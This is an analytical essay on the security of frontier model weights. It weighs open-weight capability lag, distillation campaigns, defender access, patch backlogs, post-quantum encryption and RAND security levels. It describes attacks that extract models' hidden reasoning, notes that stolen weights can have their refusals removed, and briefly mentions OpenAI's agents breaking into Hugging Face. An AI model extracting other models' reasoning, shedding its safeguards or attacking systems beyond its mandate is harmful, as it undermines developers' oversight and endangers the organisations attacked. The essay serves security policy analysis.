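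AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that the gap was perhaps five to seven months.

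| Estimate | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Open models in general, early 2026 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2, short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated network | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, simulated network | More than 7 months | AISI |

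Open-weight models are also cheap. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though this doesn't help much if the model stalls at the same step each time. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests.

### What a few months are worth

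AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. A thief with a stolen frontier model would have roughly that advantage over someone with the best open-weight model.

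Even a small difference in skill can decide whether an attack works at all. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never broke the network. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, succeeded in every completed run. An attacker whose best tool was as good as Sol would have gained a great deal by stealing Astra, despite being only two months behind.

The estimate of 4 to 7 months may also be too low for the newest models. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

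The first good evidence on this came later in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The results below are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and gives credit for partial progress. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards.

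| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited fully | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten that spring. So within a few months, an open-weight model could occasionally complete a task that had recently required a frontier model. On the browser flaws, however, Kimi K3 never reached the top level.

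The value of stealing a model therefore depends on the attacker's target. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had a way into the network. A criminal who attacks businesses like that has little need for a stolen model. A spy agency that wants a new way into Chrome would gain much more from a stolen model than from Kimi K3.

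July's figures are a poor guide to the exact gap in December because new models have appeared on both sides since. Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August, and *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) described it as close to US models at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Astra, with its perfect score on ExploitBench, came out in September.

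### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a developer asks a strong model 100,000 programming questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the skill, although its developer never sees the stronger model's weights. Companies often do this with their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run.

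Distillation becomes a problem for a developer when a competitor does it without permission. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April, Toner (2026) described reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of such campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed over 16 million interactions through more than 24,000 accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

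On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning that named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. The agencies said the six had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They said the campaigns had run since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the effort that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

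In July, OpenAI disrupted one campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its answer and OpenAI does not show to customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign but wasn't sure that all the operators were working together. It also didn't say how often they succeeded.

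That peak had about a thousandth as many requests as the interactions Anthropic counted. But the operators were after more valuable material, and OpenAI's defences at the time were weak. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to 16,000 real attempts, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. Attackers may find methods that OpenAI did not test. They also keep trying, and OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

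Stronger weight security would have prevented none of this, so CNAS is right that distillation gets around it. How far distillation can replace theft depends on how much the student model learns from the original.

### How much hacking skill a student learns

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher model's outputs its developer can collect and how much computing power the developer has for training. A student can also learn the teacher's skills without its safety measures, so successfully distilling cyber skill is worrying for much the same reason as stealing the weights.

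A White House memorandum of 23 April said that models built by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied a day later in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills as an example. AISI's later tests support the memorandum, because they placed the newer GLM-5.2 months behind the frontier. But comparing finished models can't settle the question, because nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM's skill came from distillation.

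The Decoder offers an explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have included plenty of programming but few attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block most offensive cyber requests. Kimi K3 would then have learned to program well but not to write difficult exploits. This fits Moonshot's claim, reported by CBS News, that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

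The Decoder's explanation is plausible but unproven. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into security training. But if The Decoder is right, safeguards on ordinary accounts limit what competitors can copy as well as what customers can do. On an ordinary account, Sol declined almost all of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, which leaves competitors very little to train on.

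For vetted accounts, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all of the requests, so a competitor who got hold of enough of these accounts could collect the examples that ordinary accounts lack. Wider access to the strongest cyber models therefore increases the risk of distillation, and developers have to manage that risk through vetting and monitoring. Someone who stole the weights would face neither and could generate as many examples as their hardware allowed.

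In a study it described in November, OpenAI tested how cyber skill passes from a teacher model to student models. It first trained some students to imitate exact records of the teacher's reasoning and others to imitate summaries of it. After this first stage of training, the students trained on exact records generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

The results were more mixed after OpenAI gave the models reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever leads to success. The models trained on exact records kept their advantage when they could use more computing power on each task. This suggests that the advantage shrank or disappeared when they had less, and that practice can make up for some of what a summary leaves out.

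The study supports OpenAI's decision to hide its models' reasoning. It is weaker evidence on theft, because it compares two kinds of student model rather than a student with its teacher. A student trained on exact records could beat one trained on summaries and still be far worse than the teacher. The second stage also shows that a competitor needs practice tasks and computing power as well as a collection of answers, whereas a thief gets the finished model.

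### Defenders who have less freedom than attackers

People who want to equip defenders faster can point to the complaint that Daybreak Blue's limits leave defenders worse off than attackers who use unguarded open-weight models. Max Justicz, the chief technology officer of Charge Robotics and a hobbyist security researcher, said OpenAI seemed to have "nerfed" Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities (Fernholz, *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, TechCrunch, November).

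Justicz's experience shows that Blue could still be very useful. He used it to point GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had once found a bug, and asked it to find others at least as bad. Within two hours, the model had found a severe flaw that could let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Maintainers at the Debian Project fixed the flaw after he reported it. He said he had spent a total of about $5,000 to find several exploits.

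An attacker with Kimi K3 has a weaker model than a Blue customer but fewer restrictions on using it. For some work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable or studying malicious code in the middle of an attack, fewer restrictions matter more than a stronger model. When closed models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company analysed more than 17,000 log entries with GLM-5.2, a weaker model that it ran on its own servers.

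The complaint is a good reason for OpenAI to loosen Blue's restrictions or approve more people for Daybreak Red. OpenAI has to be careful, since Justicz said he had joined Blue just by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. But it can let defenders do more without making the weights easier to steal. Wider access and weight security conflict only where they compete for the same money and staff, or where security measures delay a model's release to defenders.

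### Models that no one outside has used

A thief may be able to take a model that no customer has used yet. AISI measures the open-weight lag from a closed model's release to the release of a comparable open-weight model, so its estimate leaves out the time the closed model spends on its developer's servers before release. Competitors also can't distill a model through an API until it is available there.

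OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* shows how capable such a model can be. It describes how OpenAI's cyber team used a new model to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents first narrowed the search to about 7% of the code. In 12 hours they reported 2,308 possible bugs, and other agents reproduced 1,724 of them. The system then built working exploits for 948 separate flaws, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

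The team did this in mid-October, about three weeks before OpenAI introduced the model to customers as GPT-6 Cyber. In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to outside specialists. When the ten-day project ended, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the main version of the kernel. A thief who took the model in October could have used it to look for the remaining flaws before any outside defender had access to the model. OpenAI's team was already repairing flaws by then, which is a good reason for AI developers to start defensive work before release.

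At other times too, OpenAI has had stronger models in testing than on sale. In July it said "an even more capable pre-release model" than Sol had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

### How short would the lag have to be?

Stealing a model gains an attacker nothing if he can legally get an equally good one by the time the stolen copy is working. Suppose he needs two weeks to find hardware, install the model and remove its refusals. If he steals it on launch day, the theft is pointless only if an equally good open-weight model is released within two weeks of the launch. If he steals it six months after launch, that release could come as late as six and a half months after launch and the theft would still gain him nothing.

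The earlier example of the defenders' head start can show how much is at stake in between. In that example there are 1,000 flaws, and under wide access defenders repair 60 a month from launch. The table again gives the harm in flaw-months and assumes, for simplicity, that the thief can use his copy at once.

| Open-weight lag after launch | Theft 2 months before launch | Theft at launch | Theft 6 months after launch |
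|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9,680 | 7,680 | 2,760 |
| 7 months | 7,530 | 5,530 | 610 |
| 4 months | 5,520 | 3,520 | 0 |
| 1 month | 2,970 | 970 | 0 |
| None | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, a thief gains little or nothing by stealing a six-month-old model, so the argument is largely right for older models. But a theft at launch still does about half to three quarters of the damage it would do if the lag were a year. A theft two months before launch does considerable damage even if an equally good open-weight model comes out on launch day.

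The table overstates the thief's gain in one way, because open-weight models catch up gradually. If the attacker's free model could already find a third of these flaws, every figure would fall by a third. But the lag may be longer for the hardest work, as Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest.

The lag, which AISI calls "preparation time", also limits how long the defenders' head start can last. A five-month lag helps defenders little if organizations take six months to install a patch, but a great deal if they take a week. Equipping defenders faster therefore makes each month of the lag more useful, and a theft would take those months away.

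A developer also has to decide how well to protect a model before anyone knows how long its lead will last. AISI could measure the lag behind Opus 4.6 only after GLM-5.2 came out. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos in 6 to 12 months, and it could not have waited to see how long they took before securing the weights.

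## Whether flaws are repaired before a thief could use them

As the invented example of 1,000 flaws showed, the argument that a thief would gain little depends more on repairing flaws than on finding them. The important measure is the patch gap, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its repair on the systems people run.

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge website certificates, so that a fake bank site would look genuine. The library had a patch by 22 May, according to Anthropic, but devices that use it are not protected until they receive the patch. wolfSSL is built into other companies' products, so each company has to put the new version into its own software, and then the owner of each device has to install it.

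Repairing a flaw takes five steps: someone finds it, someone confirms that it is real, the maintainers receive a report, they release a patch, and users install the patch. Defenders' models help a great deal with finding flaws but much less with getting patches installed.

### Where a model speeds things up

By late May, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

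Confirming a flaw means reproducing it and judging how much harm it could do. Models can do part of this work. In OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, AI agents reproduced about three quarters of the possible bugs. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check the findings from its scan of open-source software, and they can't keep up. By 2 November, its disclosure dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real (Anthropic, 2026).

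Maintainers sometimes judge findings more strictly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who develops the data-transfer tool curl, checked five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability.

Maintainers have to read each report and work out a fix. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked the company to slow down. This is one reason confirmed flaws pile up before Anthropic reports them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 will be flaws that somebody else had already reported or that maintainers wouldn't bother to fix. Maintainers may not know about the rest, and a thief with a copy of the model could look for them.

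Models can also write patches, and Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. How much this helps depends on who owns the code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't need a volunteer maintainer to accept the changes.

Fixes are often slow to install for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) describes engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a system for running cloud servers, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, suggests that these projects may need different security processes. A model might help the OpenStack team test an upgrade, but someone still has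 to choose a time when the servers can go down.

### How many flaws get as far as a patch

Most of the public figures come from the companies that sell the models.

| Search | Found | Confirmed | Reported | Patch released | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, to May 2026, serious flaws | Over 10,000 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Company: Anthropic |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, to 22 May, serious flaws | 6,202 (model's estimate) | 1,094 of 1,752 checked | 530 | 75 | Company: Anthropic |
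| Same scan, to 22 May, all flaws | 23,019 | Not given | 1,596 | 97 | Company: Anthropic |
| Same scan, to 2 November, all flaws | 37,966 | 6,009 of 6,376 checked | 5,087, including 3,225 without an outside check | 629 | Company: Anthropic |
| Firefox, April release | 271 | 271 | Mozilla's own code | 271 | Company: Anthropic, about Mozilla |
| Linux kernel, October | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, 948 with working exploits | Not given | 61 by the end of the project | Company: OpenAI |
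| European review of 27 projects | Not given | 95% of the 88 that maintainers assessed | Not given | Not given | EU agencies, as told by OpenAI |

The Firefox row is the best case for defenders. Mozilla shipped all 271 fixes in one release, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Mozilla owns the code, employs the people who repair it, and can send updates straight to users' browsers.

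In the European review by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, maintainers confirmed about 84 of the 88 issues they assessed. This evidence of accuracy is encouraging for the second step, but it doesn't show how many issues they repaired. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and OpenAI says fixes are available for all four.

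Anthropic's open-source scan gives the fullest picture of the middle steps because the company published counts at two dates. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the counts for 22 May. Between then and 2 November, Anthropic reported another 3,491 flaws and maintainers patched another 532. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

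In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because maintainers were still early in the 90 days that the industry customarily allows them. That explanation was reasonable then, but it no longer holds for the first 1,596 reports, which were more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 of them, or 61%, would still have had no known patch. The share of neglected flaws may be lower, because some reports were mistaken and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

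Anthropic also says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. That figure is hard to reconcile with a backlog of this size unless it covers only flaws that have already been patched, in which case it leaves out the slowest repairs.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data seemed "fishy". About five months after Glasswing's launch, Garrity compared the dashboard with Anthropic's detailed ledger of findings and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in finding fault with rival lists, but anyone can repeat the count. Either figure was a small fraction of what Anthropic had reported by then, so the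 dispute makes little difference to the main point.

None of these counts measures whether patches were installed on the machines that need them. Anthropic itself warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. The evidence is therefore weakest on installation, the last step, which determines whether a thief's attack works.

### What the counts leave out

The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Garrity found that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers with little time may sensibly postpone minor flaws. If so, the 12% they had patched by November would include more than 12% of the serious flaws.

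However, an attacker needs only one working route. Suppose a company's systems contain 50 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the company has a 95% chance of repairing each in time. Its chance of repairing all 50 is only about 8% (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). With a 99% chance of repairing each flaw, that rises to about 61%. Real attackers often have to combine several flaws, which improves the company's chances, but a high repair rate can still leave most companies open to someone who searches patiently.

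Releasing a patch also puts anyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw from what changed. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement, and he argues that everyone should therefore patch at the same time.

Researchers customarily publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after its patch. If half of the machines that still need a patch get it each month, about 35% would be unprotected when the details come out. Some attackers don't wait that long. The attacks in Mosk's study of Glasswing firms all came within a month of disclosure, so an organization that takes six weeks to install a patch would have been too late for all of them.

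Slow installation of patches mostly helps attackers who have stolen nothing, while slow work at the earlier steps leaves flaws for a thief to use. Before a patch comes out, an attacker needs a very good model, a stolen bug report or luck to learn of the flaw. Afterwards, he can use the patch to locate the flaw, and a weaker model may be enough to write the exploit. A stolen frontier model would still do it faster and for harder flaws.

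Some equipment never gets patched, even when defenders find the flaws. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. The team tested the findings on real systems, and MikroTik released fixes that stopped the attacks CERT Polska had observed, according to OpenAI. Supporters of defender access hope for this result, but a small office that has forgotten it has a router may never install the fixes. Old devices can be worse, because the manufacturer may have stopped making updates or gone out of business.

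### Do two users of one model find the same flaws?

Other open-source developers also saw people report the same flaws. Clemens Lang, a Red Hat engineer whom Bagnall quotes, had seen several groups that used language models report the same flaw while it was still meant to be secret. Bagnall estimated that people reported about a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once, while the invalid reports all seemed to be wrong in different ways. The developer Greg Dahlman doubted that one user's work on a secret flaw would leak to others through a model, because embargoes last at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer (iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). The duplicates more likely come from people asking similar models similar questions.

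Even when a third of the known flaws have been found twice, a thief could still find flaws that defenders missed. Suppose two teams each find 60 flaws in a program, and 30 of these are the same. Together they have found 90 flaws, a third of them twice, much as in Samba. If the searches were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find, each team found half of the program's flaws. The program would then have about 120, including 30 that neither team found. A thief who searched equally well would find about 15 of those 30. In practice, some flaws are harder to find than others, so the teams probably missed more than 30, but the thief would also find a smaller share of them.

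### Defenders who don't have the model

OpenAI has given access to ENISA and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian systems. NATO has used as many as 300 billion tokens a month. These are mostly large public bodies with security staff. Organizations outside the access programs differ in what they lack. People who write software need a model to find flaws in it, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may have neither an account nor the time to use one. A water company or clinic that only runs other people's software has less need of a model. It needs people to install patches and money to replace old machines, which an API account doesn't provide. Wider access would help software makers most. Anthropic has said it wants to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the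 patches installed.

### When the flaw is in the encryption

An argument that relies on quick repair is weakest for encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption in use.

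Two computers can agree on a secret key over an open line by relying on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. Digital signatures, which prove that a software update comes from its maker, rely on similar problems. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so governments were already replacing the cryptography that relies on them with post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. If an AI model finds a shortcut through one of these problems, every product that depends on that problem has a weakness that no single maintainer can repair.

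In a joint statement, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This is their current assessment, made in consultation with the companies. They still called on industry and government to upgrade quickly.

The public doesn't know what the companies found. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as people use it today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade,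 Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several older methods but doesn't claim that anyone has broken them. So the discoveries may be minor, or may matter only once large quantum computers exist.

Replacing encryption takes years even when everyone agrees it is necessary. An organization has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including inside products it bought from others. Then it has to change both ends of each connection without cutting off systems that still need to communicate. A model could probably help search the code, but it can't do much about a chip that checks the signature on its own startup software. The NSA warns that such parts may be "difficult or impossible to update" after purchase. The agency recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies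 to strengthen defenses*.

Official deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption range from 2027 to 2035. New purchases for US national security systems must use it from 1 January 2027, but that doesn't replace equipment already in service. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that an executive order had moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030, but Matishak and Martin gave 2035 as the final date, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The UK wants large organizations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff.

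Even a perfect replacement for a vulnerable encryption method can't protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can decrypt it later. Suppose a spy agency copied a diplomat's encrypted messages in 2026, and the messages will be sensitive until 2046. If the diplomat switches to new encryption in 2030, it protects only later messages. If the spy agency learns to break the old method in 2035, it can read the 2026 messages 11 years before they become harmless. Monitoring the network won't help either, because the spy agency decrypts the messages on its own computers.

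A thief who stole a model capable of such a discovery could try to repeat it without telling anyone. That might take a lot of computing power and an expert to guide the work, and could well fail. The thief might do better to steal the result, since a method for breaking encryption can fit into a short document, while the weights of a frontier model may fill a terabyte. CBS News noted that any such methods the AI companies discover could be stolen. The companies therefore have to protect their research notes as carefully as their weights.

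Securing the weights also can't delay attackers for as long as the replacement will take. If open-weight models keep trailing by roughly the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured, they could make the same discoveries years before the 2030 deadline. A delay would still help somewhat, because secrets matter less over time. If half of the copied secrets stop mattering every five years, about 8% of them would stop mattering during a seven-month delay. Giving defenders API access would not protect any data that has already been copied.

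## How much weight security the argument leaves standing

Many of the flaws defenders have found have not been fixed, so developers still have reason to guard their weights. How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them and how long a stolen copy would stay useful.

### Which attacker each level is meant to stop

RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights after interviewing more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines each level by the most capable attacker the developer should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

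| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at everyone | Multifactor login, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, a record of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Approval by more than one person, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
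| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, audited hardware |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) described the levels as guidelines rather than a compliance regime, so placing a company at SL3 is a matter of judgement.

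The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer. He would get through two layers 9% of the time, four about 0.8%, and eight less than 0.01%. But if someone has left a second copy of the weights behind a single layer, his chance of reaching the weights is 30% again. RAND warns that spare copies can defeat otherwise thorough security.

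### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In a story carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She said even SL3 was well below what they would need against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

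Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's summary of its August risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new chains of zero-days, and Anthropic conceded that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Anthropic calls these protections ASL-3, after its own AI Safety Levels, but they are not the same as RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop at least some insiders.

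The August report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly renewal of privileged logins. Anthropic removed the caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both replied to the Financial Times, and newmoney's Greek account of the story, *Financial Times*, summarises their replies. Anthropic said it had worked especially hard on protecting its models and had invested more in recent months. It called protection against states a national security problem that needs government help. OpenAI said its weights were among its highest priorities and that it had several layers of defence. In that summary, neither company claims it could stop a capable state.

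The evidence that Anthropic can't reliably stop a capable state is strong, because the company says so itself. For OpenAI, the evidence comes from Rosen, the Financial Times' sources, and Anthropic's remark about the whole industry. The exact security level matters less, because even a full SL3 would leave both companies exposed to the attackers who could run the most copies of a stolen model.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

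The International AI Safety Report found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and no developer or government appears to have confirmed one since. According to newmoney, the assessments behind the Financial Times story cover how well the companies could resist an attack and include no finding that one succeeded.

OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers two incidents that sound like weight theft but are not. In one, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distillation. In the other, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code. That code is for the program around the model and does not contain the weights.

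However, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of weights from models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The International AI Safety Report presumably did not count these leaks as thefts.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learns of most attacks by the best-resourced states. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model by now, and a 30% chance that such a theft would have become public. After hearing of no theft, they should lower the 20% only to about 15% (0.14 ÷ 0.94).

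### What stronger protection costs

Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access. These steps could slow research. An engineer who now downloads a software library in seconds might have to wait for someone to inspect it. Under RAND's recommendations for SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a running service.

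The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of authorized people to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests having researchers work through a narrow interface, so they can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it.

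Strong protection also takes a long time to build. In 2024 RAND estimated that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and put in place. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while advances in AI come months apart. A developer that waits until a model proves dangerous will be too late to build a secure data centre for it.

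A single model may need strong protection for less than a year before attackers have something as good, but the same building can protect its successors, so its cost should be judged across all of them. If a secure facility takes three years to build, works for five more, and houses a new model every six months, it protects ten models. However, the security slows research on every model, which may also delay the tools that defenders are waiting for.

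The highest security level, SL5, currently conflicts with API access. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that SL5 was not yet possible. It recommended developing hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. Until such hardware exists, a developer can isolate a model before release but has to give up some of that isolation to let defenders use it.

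### Do more users mean more places to steal from?

In normal use, an API account gives a new defender no way to read the weights. But the servers that answer their requests need the weights in memory, so more use can mean copies on more servers, in more data centres and at more cloud companies. Anthropic's risk report describes this as a growing problem, because new computing power comes online at providers whose security varies.

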